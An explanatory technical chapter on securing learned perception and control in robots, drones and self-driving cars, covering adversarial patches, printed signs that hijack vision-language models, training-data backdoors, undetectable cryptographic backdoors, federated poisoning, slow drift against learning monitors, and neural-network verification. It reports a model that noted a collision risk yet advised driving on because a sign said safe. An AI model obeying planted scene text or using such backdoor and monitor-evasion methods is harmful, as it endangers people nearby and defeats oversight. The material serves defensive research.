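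Printed patterns can also make robot arms fail. Many newer arms use a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), an 18-centimetre patch placed in the workspace cut a real arm's success rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 trials per condition. *Tex3D* (2026) puts the pattern on the object the robot handles and reports failure rates of up to 96.7% across tests in simulation and on a real robot.

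*Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that steers a self-driving car to a destination the attacker chooses, which is harder than making the car fail. The attacker's vehicle drives in front with a screen on its rear. It tracks the victim's car with a camera and changes the pattern on the screen whenever that car strays from the attacker's route. In simulation, the attack hijacked 34 of 39 routes against each of two driving models. In a much more modest hardware test, a small model car programmed to drive straight along an indoor track steered about 20 degrees left or 13 degrees right on average, depending on the pattern on a phone in front of it.

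The simulated cars ran no red lights and braked hard less often than in normal driving, although they failed to stop properly at two of five stop signs. A safety monitor that checks for imminent collisions would seldom have intervened. A separate program that compared the car's position with the passenger's planned route would probably have detected the first wrong turn.

Attacks on research models don't always carry over to products. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published methods for hiding stop signs and speed limit signs on four popular cars. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and method, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. However, some attacks succeeded every time against certain functions of some cars.

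One likely reason for the low rate is that the cars remember a sign, once detected, until they have passed it. Suppose the detector gets *n* independent chances to see a sign, and an attack fools it with probability *p* each time. Hiding a real sign requires success every time, while adding a fake one requires success only once:

P(hide) = pⁿ and P(fake) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a car has ten chances to detect a sign and remembers any sign it detects. A patch that hides a real sign 90% of the time on each chance keeps it hidden through all ten in only 35% of cases. A fake sign that fools the car just 10% of the time on each chance enters its memory in 65% of cases. The memory therefore protects against hidden signs but makes fake ones more dangerous.

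### Signs that a robot obeys

An attacker can also use written text to mislead robots that can read. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested robots controlled by vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text. In one simulation, a drone had to make an emergency landing on one of two roofs, one clear and one strewn with debris. Without a sign, it always chose the clear roof. When the researchers put a sign on the cluttered roof marking it as safe, the drone went there in 92% of runs.

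They then printed signs and tried them on a real robot vehicle. Another vehicle blocked its way, so the correct decision was to stop. The table gives the share of cases in which the model told the robot to drive on:

| Model | No sign | Sign on the vehicle in front | Sign beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| InternVL | 17.4% | 54.3% | 42.1% |

In one case, GPT-4o described the vehicle ahead and noted that driving forward could cause a collision, but still recommended continuing because the sign suggested it was safe. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may behave differently. Making the signs effective also took careful design. In the landing task, well-chosen words in a plain design fooled GPT-4o 25.5% of the time, and adjusting the sign's appearance as well raised this to 72.8%.

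*The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI* (2025) calls such attacks "indirect environmental jailbreaks", because the attacker never addresses the robot directly. The robot becomes a confused deputy, like the compiler that overwrote the billing records, because it uses its legitimate control over its wheels on a stranger's behalf. Message authentication can't prevent this, because the words arrive in an authentic image from the robot's own camera. An attacker could presumably use a loudspeaker in the same way against a robot that takes spoken orders.

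The obvious defences make a robot much less useful. A household robot could accept orders only from the people who live there, but a self-driving car has to obey an unfamiliar road worker holding a sign. Removing all text from the car's images would also stop it from reading that sign. Burbano and colleagues conclude that the robot must judge whether an instruction is appropriate to its situation and mission, but this leaves the judgement to the same kind of model that the attacker's sign fooled.

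A simpler rule would be to let text in the scene make the robot more cautious but never less. A sign could then stop the car, but it couldn't authorise driving on while a separate obstacle sensor detects something in the way. Vandals could still halt traffic with fake stop signs, as they already can with human drivers. The survey drone avoids this problem because its vision model can't read. Its builder should consider that before replacing the model with one that can.

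### Training data with a hidden trigger

An attacker can also change the model before the robot is in use. In data poisoning, the attacker adds bad examples to the training data. The model can learn a backdoor from these examples, meaning behaviour that appears only when a trigger, such as a particular object, is present.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttackVLA*, tested backdoors in three vision-language-action models. They altered 4% of the training demonstrations by placing an object in the scene, adding a phrase to the instruction, and replacing the correct movements with a sequence of their own. Training then minimises

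error on clean examples + error on poisoned examples

so the model learns both jobs. Ordinary tests measure only how well it does the first.

In simulation, the trigger made the robot carry out the attacker's entire sequence in 58.4% of trials on average, with rates from 10% to 100% depending on the model and the set of tasks. On a real Franka arm, the attack succeeded in 50% of trials, nearly as often as the arm completed its normal tasks without the trigger (60%). Simulation can exaggerate the danger, though. An older backdoor that makes the gripper let go worked in more than 90% of simulated trials on the same model but in only 20% on the real arm.

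The defences tested in simulation did badly. Adding noise to the images or slightly garbling the instructions made no difference. A second language model that screened the instructions reduced the backdoor's success rate from 75% to 55%. Putting a protective sentence before each instruction stopped the backdoor completely, but the robot then failed all its normal tasks.

Many robot makers start from a published model and fine-tune it (train it further) on their own data. A backdoor in the published model may survive fine-tuning, and *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) describes backdoors designed to do so. The survey drone's builder could face the same problem with a vision model bought from a supplier. Secure boot and attestation would accept the approved file, and the test flights would go well unless the trigger happened to be in view.

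### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that even better testing cannot expose some backdoors, if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold. In their setting, a customer pays a dishonest trainer to build a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories.

Their first construction works on any classifier *h*. The trainer adds a check for a digital signature hidden in tiny changes to the input:

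- if the input contains a valid signature, the model gives the answer that the trainer wants;
- otherwise, it gives the usual answer, h(x).

A tester who found an input on which the two models differ would in effect have forged a signature. The theorem therefore assumes that nobody can forge signatures in polynomial time. It also assumes that the tester can only send inputs and observe answers, because someone who read the model's code might notice the signature check.

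The second construction produces a backdoor that is undetectable even to a tester who has all the weights and the training data. The trainer runs the agreed training method correctly on the agreed data, and tampers only with the random numbers that the method starts from. The proof covers two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer. It assumes that certain mathematical problems, including some about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), are hard to solve. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether other popular training methods allow the same trick, so the proof doesn't show that anyone could hide such a backdoor in a modern robot's network. It does show that a model can pass every efficient test and still contain a backdoor.

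Three ways to neutralise a backdoor without finding it all have limits. The customer could supply the random numbers and demand a proof that the trainer ran the agreed method, but this takes a lot of computation and is unsuitable when the trainer is hired to choose the method. A little extra training doesn't remove the signature backdoor. Adding random noise to each input can disrupt the hidden signal, but only if the customer knows roughly how large that signal is.

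Attackers who can only poison the data have less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through its training labels. If training on those labels can teach the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and get a model that recognises it too. The attacker therefore can't install a trigger rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn. This fits Kaneko's experiments on four language models, in which no backdoor was both effective for the attacker and impossible for the defender to reconstruct.

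The proof offers limited reassurance in practice because the defender needs examples that set off the trigger, and a builder rarely has any before something goes wrong. It also doesn't cover attackers who craft the training images themselves, choose the random numbers or edit the weights. The survey drone's builder is therefore better off training the model in-house, even on data from a doubtful source, than buying a finished model, whose supplier would effectively join the trusted computing base.

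### One update, a whole fleet

A fleet usually runs a single model, so one bad update can affect every vehicle. If an attacker controls the builder's training server, the builder will sign the poisoned model as usual. Trying the update on a few drones first probably wouldn't reveal a backdoor, because it would show only if its trigger appeared during those flights.

Some fleets also let the vehicles contribute to training. In federated learning, each vehicle trains on its own data and sends only the resulting change in weights, *u*, to a server. The simplest server averages the changes from all *N* vehicles:

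new weights = old weights + (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_N) / N

One compromised vehicle can shift this average by any amount if it sends a large enough change, just as one altimeter could distort the average height. Servers can defend against this by discarding changes that differ too much from the rest.

Attackers can adapt their changes to a learned model so that they pass screening. *Poster: FedWM-Guard* (2026) considers cars that share a world model, which predicts how a traffic scene will develop. Compromised cars with valid credentials send changes that keep the model's next-moment prediction accurate but spoil the predictions further ahead, which the cars use for planning. A screening test that checks only the next moment would accept these changes. The server also has to tolerate some variation because honest cars with slow connections send outdated changes that differ from the rest, and malicious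 changes within that range can go unnoticed.

*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) distinguishes attacks that make the shared model worse from backdoors, which leave its normal accuracy intact. *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2025) studied both in networks where vehicles exchange models without a server. Backdoors did more damage than the other attacks and needed few poisoned samples. There seems to be no public test on a working fleet comparable to the flights against commercial drones, so it is hard to say how often such attacks would succeed.

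Discarding outliers works only while most vehicles are uncompromised, a limitation that *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) acknowledges in its own design. Relying on this is risky in a fleet with identical software, because the same flaw can affect many vehicles at once. The survey drone's builder can avoid the problem by training centrally on images that staff have reviewed. This gives up some useful field data, but a survey company with a hundred drones can probably do without it.

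### Why an end-to-end network has no inner boundary

Engineers can build a self-driving system from separate modules, such as ones for detecting objects, tracking them, planning a path and steering. Alternatively, they can train a single network end to end to turn camera images into a planned path or even steering commands.

An early layer of an end-to-end network might combine its inputs like this:

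z = f(W₁ · image + W₂ · position + W₃ · instruction)

where *f* is a simple function applied to each number. Every number in *z* can depend on all three inputs, and the later layers mix them further. Now suppose the builder wants a rule that an instruction may change the destination but must not affect emergency braking. Somebody would have to find the numbers that carry braking and nothing else. Training doesn't assign such roles, and the next round of training may change them.

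The last boundary that engineers can enforce is at the network's output, because nobody knows how to write a rule for which numbers to let through between its layers. A separation kernel could put the first ten layers in one partition and the rest in another, but the gateway between them would need such a rule. Many end-to-end driving systems have a usable boundary at the output, because the network produces waypoints and a simple controller turns them into steering and speed, as Sun and colleagues describe. The survey drone's gateway sits at a similar point.

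In a modular system, the data between modules has an agreed meaning, so engineers can check it. A planner can reject a detection of a pedestrian moving at 200 km/h, or compare a detected obstacle with a radar reading. Later modules may also correct earlier mistakes. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work in which an attack made a detector miss more than 70% of objects but did not affect how the complete system drove.

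Modularity also has drawbacks. Each module passes on only the information its designers thought to include. A list of objects may give a cyclist's position and speed but omit the glance over the shoulder that suggests a turn. An end-to-end network could learn to use that glance. Someone also has to define and maintain every interface between modules.

Modules can also pass on false data in a valid form. The drones that followed the umbrella had a separate tracker and controller, and the controller responded correctly to a bounding box that was too small. As with a false GPS position, detecting the error requires an independent measurement, perhaps from a small radar that measures the distance to the person.

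It isn't clear from experiments whether end-to-end or modular designs are safer overall. In *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), interfering with the camera images of two end-to-end driving systems in simulation cut their driving scores by up to 99%. The study didn't test a modular system under the same attack, so it can't settle the comparison. For a machine that can hurt people, the ability to check the data between modules seems worth some loss of performance.

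### Monitors that learn the wrong normal

A security monitor can be a learned component too, like the statistical models of normal behaviour that CISA describes for industrial plants. Equipment wears and seasons change, so such a monitor often keeps learning. An attacker can exploit this by changing the readings so slowly that each one still looks normal.

Suppose a monitor watches the water pressure in a pipe. It keeps a baseline *m* and, after each reading *x*, updates it by

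m ← m + a(x − m)

The monitor raises an alarm if the pressure reading *x* differs from the baseline *m* by more than *L*. An attacker who keeps the pressure below the baseline, but just within this limit, lowers the baseline by almost a·L per reading. With one reading a minute, a = 0.01 and L = 0.2 bar, the baseline falls by about 0.002 bar a minute. After about 500 minutes, a little over eight hours, it has fallen from 4 bar to 3 bar and the monitor treats 3 bar as normal, although a sudden drop to that pressure would have set off the alarm.

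Making the monitor learn ten times more slowly would lengthen the attack to about three and a half days, but it would also cause more false alarms when demand changes for ordinary reasons. A fixed limit works better. If pressure in the pipe should never fall below 3.5 bar, an alarm at that level shouldn't depend on anything the monitor has learned. Engineers can also keep a copy of the original baseline and have a person approve any large departure from it.

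*Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) examines this kind of attack on autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce normal readings and flag those they reproduce poorly. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) covers similar detectors in industrial plants. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* describes compromised cars that send poisoned updates to a shared attack detector so that it misses real attacks across the fleet.

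An attacker may not need to change what the monitor has learned. Xie and colleagues tested their umbrella against PercepGuard, a learned monitor that checks whether a tracked box moves like the kind of object it is supposed to contain. PercepGuard flagged 60.7% of the original attacks. When the researchers redesigned the umbrella's pattern to keep the box's movement plausible, the rate fell to 2.8%.

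## What can be verified about a component that learns?

PercepGuard's results got much worse when attackers redesigned one umbrella, so the survey drone's builder wants stronger evidence than a test result for the vision model. The seL4 kernel has a mathematical proof, and researchers can now prove some properties of neural networks too. Their methods work well for small networks with a few physical inputs. For networks that process images, the proofs mostly cover tiny changes to single pictures.

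### What a proof needs

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) lists three inputs to formal verification: a model *S* of the system, a model *E* of its environment, and a property Φ that the system should have. A verifier checks whether *S* satisfies Φ in *E*, and typically produces a counterexample if it doesn't. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) applies the same scheme to a self-driving car with a learned vision system. Learned perception makes all three inputs harder to supply.

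To prove that a model detects pedestrians, somebody has to define mathematically which images contain one. A colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels is a list of three million numbers. Nobody can write a rule that picks out the lists showing a child half hidden by a parked car but not those showing a poster of a child. *VERIFAI* (2019), which describes a toolkit for analysing AI-based systems, calls a formal specification for perception "extremely difficult, if not impossible". Labelled images don't solve this, because they give examples of pedestrians rather than a definition.

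The environment makes verification difficult. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) points out that programmers verify ordinary software against a known model of the machine, while robots work in places their designers know only partly. Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone could list all the relevant variables for a car in rush-hour traffic. A model that allows almost anything to happen doesn't help much either, because the verifier then reports many failures that could never occur.

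A proof about a learned component applies only to one fixed set of weights. When developers retrain a vision model to handle new kinds of input, the proof for the old weights does not cover the new ones.

Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying the whole system instead of the learned component. A requirement such as "the car keeps a minimum distance from every object" is easy to write down and doesn't mention vision. This solves the specification problem, but the proof still has to relate that distance to the camera's output, so much of the difficulty shifts to modeling the environment.

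### A network with two neurons

A small example shows how verifiers handle a network. Suppose a learned program keeps the drone on a planned line. Its input *x* is the drone's sideways distance from the line, between −1 and 1 metres, and its output *y* is the speed in metres per second at which the drone should move back. (A separate program chooses the direction.) The network is

h₁ = max(0, x)

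h₂ = max(0, −x)

y = h₁ + h₂

The function max(0, ·), known as a ReLU, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The builder wants to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.5. Testing a thousand values of *x* would leave gaps between them, so a verifier calculates with whole ranges:

1. Both *x* and −x lie between −1 and 1.
2. So h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1.
3. So *y* lies between 0 and 2.

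The limit of 2 is correct but too loose to prove the property. It allows for h₁ and h₂ both being 1, which would require *x* to be 1 and −1 at once. The verifier therefore splits the problem at zero:

| Range of x | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |

Together the two rows prove that *y* never exceeds 1. If the builder had asked for a limit of 0.8, the verifier could have returned x = 1 as a counterexample.

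The computation needed for splitting grows quickly with the number of ReLUs. Each ReLU can be on or off, so a network with *n* of them may need 2ⁿ cases, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ when *n* is 300.

### From ACAS Xu to traffic signs

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that verifiers can often avoid most of these cases. They studied 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network had 300 ReLUs, while earlier dedicated tools had handled perhaps 10 to 20 in a single layer. Reluplex searches for a counterexample and lets some ReLUs temporarily take impossible values while it adjusts the others. It splits a ReLU into its two cases only when adjustment isn't enough. It can still be very slow in the worst case, because the problem is NP-complete and no known method is fast on every network.

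Katz and colleagues proved that the networks always report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away, and never when it is close and on a collision course. Engineers could state these properties because each network takes just five numbers, such as distance, speed and direction, so "far away" can be defined as a range of distances. "Contains a pedestrian" can't be defined this way for an image, because it doesn't correspond to a range of pixel values.

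Verifiers have improved a lot since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on 13 tools and on networks with between about 100 and 138 million parameters, which are mostly weights. The table shows the best tool's result on five of the benchmarks:

| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
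|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Stability of a simulated quadcopter's controller | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Small photographs in 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Large photographs (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Three tools solved every ACAS Xu problem. None proved any property of the traffic sign networks, though the best one found 36 counterexamples. The success with the largest network is less impressive than the network's size suggests, because some of the properties tested on it allowed only one pixel to change.

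Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, although the winner did so only once. The runner-up, Vibecheck, made no such errors in the main track. Its developers call it "vibe-coded", which usually means that AI wrote most of the code. A computer can check the seL4 proof step by step, but these tools don't yet have to produce a checkable proof when they report success. Ladner and colleagues want to require one eventually. Until then, a builder who relies on a verifier's answer has to add the verifier to the trusted computing base.

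### A hundredth of a millimetre

Most proofs about image networks concern local robustness. The verifier starts with one picture *x* and considers every picture *x′* in which

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every colour value i

The network is robust at a picture *x* if it gives the same label to every picture whose colour values each differ from those of *x* by at most ε. At ε = 1/255, each colour value may change by at most one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A proof of robustness rules out every change within this limit that would alter the label, including changes that no tester would think of.

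A patterned tarpaulin changes thousands of pixels by far more than one step, so such a proof wouldn't cover it. The next frame from the drone's camera would also need its own proof. One competition benchmark lets the camera itself move, and the best tools proved 93 of its 100 properties. Its example movements are a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre and a turn of 0.00025 degrees, much smaller than a hovering drone's movement between frames.

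Robust networks also tend to be less accurate. One network trained for provable robustness (described in Ladner et al.) correctly labels 83.5% of small photographs in ten categories, but verifiers could prove robustness at ε = 2/255 for only 66.0% of the photographs. A similar network trained for changes of 8/255 labels 57.2% correctly, with proofs for 35.5%. Ordinary networks commonly label more than 95% correctly, so a builder who wants proofs has to accept many more mistakes on normal images.

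### Following the whole loop

Even a proof covering every image wouldn't establish that a machine is safe. A small error in the same direction at every step can steer the drone into the mast, while one badly wrong answer may do no harm if the next one corrects it. For example, Reluplex proved several properties of the ACAS Xu networks, but *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) reports that the prototype is unsafe when the analysis follows the aircraft from one advisory to the next.

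With a camera in the loop, the verifier also needs a model of what the camera would see in each state. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, studied a simulated car that must brake for a stationary obstacle. One network estimates the distance from a 32 by 32 pixel image, and another chooses how hard to brake, 20 times a second. An image generator replaces the camera. The researchers divided the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and analysed each one as follows:

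1. They simulated many runs from the cell. If any of them hit the obstacle, they marked the whole cell unsafe.
2. Otherwise, they calculated bounds on every image the generator could produce there, then on the distance estimates, the braking commands and the car's next states. They repeated this for about 12 seconds of driving.
3. If the bounds were too loose, they split the cell further or worked backwards from the collisions.

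| Image generator | Safe cells | Unsafe cells | Unresolved | Computing time (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale, from earlier work | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour, new | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

An earlier method left 38% of the greyscale cells unresolved, so this is progress. The high number of unsafe cells may not be due to the networks, since some cells may start so close to the obstacle that no controller could stop in time.

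The guarantee applies only when the image generator supplies the car's images, so it does not extend to a car with a camera. Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested their generators on simulated frames, and no theorem relates the generated images to real ones. The complete greyscale result also relies on the less faithful generator. Its images scored 0.449 for similarity to the simulator's frames, where 1 is a perfect match, while the new colour generator's images scored 0.823. Neither generator is meant to cover an attacker who drives ahead with a patterned screen.

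Better perception also makes the proof harder. In about 10 GPU-hours, the researchers could verify 10 cells with a larger network whose average distance error was 0.17 metres, and 120 cells with a simpler one whose error was 0.38 metres. The proof also takes more computation as the number of state variables grows. Dividing two variables into 100 steps each gives 10,000 cells, but doing the same for the six variables of a drone's position and speed in three dimensions would give 10¹². Smarter ways of dividing the states might reduce that number, but probably not to near 10,000.

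### Three billion hours

Testing needs no model of the camera, because the real drone flies with its real camera. But clean tests support weaker claims than many people expect. If each flight fails independently with probability *p*, the probability of *n* flights without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest *p* that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have not yet had a serious adverse event. It works for *n* above about 30.

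Designers of airliners commonly aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that by testing would take about three billion hours without a failure. A company with 100 drones that each make ten 20-minute flights a day logs about 333 hours daily, so it would need roughly 25,000 years. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods can't establish such rates, even for software with built-in redundancy. Littlewood found in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

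A survey drone doesn't have to be as reliable as an airliner. A year without failures would show that this fleet fails less than once in about 40,000 hours, which may be enough. But if the builder retrains the vision model every month, each version logs only about 10,000 hours. A month without failures is consistent with a rate as high as one failure in 3,300 hours, or one every ten days across the fleet. The builder can count the older flights only by showing that the new version is at least as good as the old one, which was the purpose of the tests.

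The flights also aren't fully independent. A hundred drones over wheat fields in July all meet similar light and crops, so their flight hours provide less evidence about how a drone will perform over a snowy quarry than the same number of hours in varied conditions would.

An attacker breaks the calculation altogether. Let *p* be the failure probability on ordinary flights, *q* the share of flights that somebody attacks, and *s* the attacker's success rate. The drone then fails on a share

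(1 − q)·p + q·s

of its flights. Ordinary tests limit only *p*. Suppose 3,000 clean flights put it below 0.1%. If an attacker targets one flight in a hundred and succeeds 60% of the time, as the umbrella did against the DJI Neo, the drone fails on at least 0.6% of flights. Hiring attackers to test the drone gives an estimate of *s* for the attacks they try, but *q* depends on how many people want to bring down drones next year.

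### Recognising unfamiliar images

Since tests cover only familiar conditions, the drone could try to notice when it has left them. A typical detector summarises each image as a list of numbers *zᵢ*, often taken from inside the vision model, and compares them with their averages *μᵢ* and typical spreads *σᵢ* in the training images:

D² = Σ ((zᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ)²

It raises an alarm if *D* exceeds a threshold. If 1% of ordinary images cross the threshold and the drone takes one image a second, a 20-minute flight has about 12 false alarms. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but also lets more strange images through.

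The model may handle an unfamiliar image well, such as its first snowy field, yet misread a tarpaulin whose summary numbers look ordinary. An attacker can also design the pattern to keep *D* low, much as the redesigned umbrella evaded PercepGuard. These detectors are therefore more useful against fog or a dirty lens than against an attacker. They are still worth having on the drone if the response is mild, such as skipping the requested waypoint.

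Seshia and colleagues propose an easier check, in which engineers work out which assumptions about the environment are enough to guarantee safety and the machine monitors those assumptions while it runs. This suits the new image generator in the braking study, whose settings stand for physical quantities such as lighting. If a proof covers a certain range of brightness, a light sensor could detect when the light falls outside that range. The older generators use random noise with no physical meaning, which no sensor could measure. Even with the new generator, the light sensor would not flag a tarpaulin laid out in good light, because it would satisfy every assumption about brightness.

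### When the model changes

Attestation identifies the vision model's weights but doesn't establish how the model behaves. Identical weights can even behave differently on different computers, because computers round numbers. With ordinary 32-bit numbers,

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

A graphics chip may add the same numbers in a different order from the computer that ran the tests. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect such differences and change their behaviour. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. A dishonest supplier could presumably use this method to sell a model that misbehaves only on the drone's chip. The builder should therefore run the tests on that chip, and attestation should cover the software libraries and the code that prepares the images as well as the weights.

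An old proof sometimes still holds after retraining if it left a margin. In the two-neuron network, all four weights are 1 or −1, and *y* never exceeds 1 although the limit is 1.5. If retraining changes each weight by at most 0.1, *y* can reach at most 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21, so the property still holds. Such a simple argument rarely works for large networks, because retraining can shift millions of weights and the small changes add up from layer to layer. The builder therefore usually has to run the verifier and the tests again.

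Releasing an update in stages limits the damage from mistakes but provides little evidence about rare ones. If ten drones make 700 flights in a week without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/700, or about 0.4%, which would mean about four failures a day once all 100 drones have the update. If the mission computers have processing power to spare, the builder can also run the new model on the whole fleet without letting it request waypoints, and compare its choices with the old model's. This collects evidence from 1,000 flights a day at little risk, but it doesn't test how the new model handles the results of its own choices.

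The drones should also keep the previous version so that the builder can quickly undo a bad update. An attacker might exploit this to bring back a version with a known flaw, so the flight controller should accept only versions on a current signed list.

### Verifying the boundary instead

The builder can avoid most of these problems by treating the vision model as hostile and verifying the gateway that receives its waypoints. The gateway's rules concern the survey area, the mast and the battery, so nobody has to define what an image shows. The proof assumes nothing about the model's behavior, so it still holds after the builder retrains the model.

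Such a proof doesn't show that the model works well. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) points out that a safety check around a controller accepts or rejects its commands without guaranteeing anything about the controller itself. If the gateway rejected every waypoint the model requested, the drone would be safe but unable to do its job.

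Some harmful outputs lie within every permitted limit. A command to drive at 50 km/h in the correct lane is safe on an empty street but could kill a child standing in that lane. A boundary can enforce "brake for obstacles" only if it has information about obstacles, and if that information comes from the learned model, the boundary inherits the model's mistakes. Designers should therefore ask of each rule whether the machine can check it without relying on the component the rule is meant to limit.

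The drone's position, speed and battery charge pass this test as long as their sensors are sound. In the car, a radar can at least detect that something is in the way without recognising it as a child, though the car may then also brake for things that don't matter. Where no independent sensor can do the job, the learned model is part of the trusted computing base, however little anyone can prove about it. The other option is to set tighter limits, which can make the product hard to sell. Few people would buy a car that can't exceed 10 km/h, even though it could operate with a much less capable pedestrian detector.

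The survey results are harder to protect than the flight, because no rule about waypoints stops the model from recording a sinkhole as level ground. If a surveyor checks 300 points on foot and all are correct, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of the points are wrong. This holds even against an attacker, provided that the surveyor picks the points at random after the drone has delivered its results. But an attacker who falsifies a single point out of 10,000 has a 97% chance of escaping that check, and one false point may be enough to cause harm if somebody later builds a wall there.
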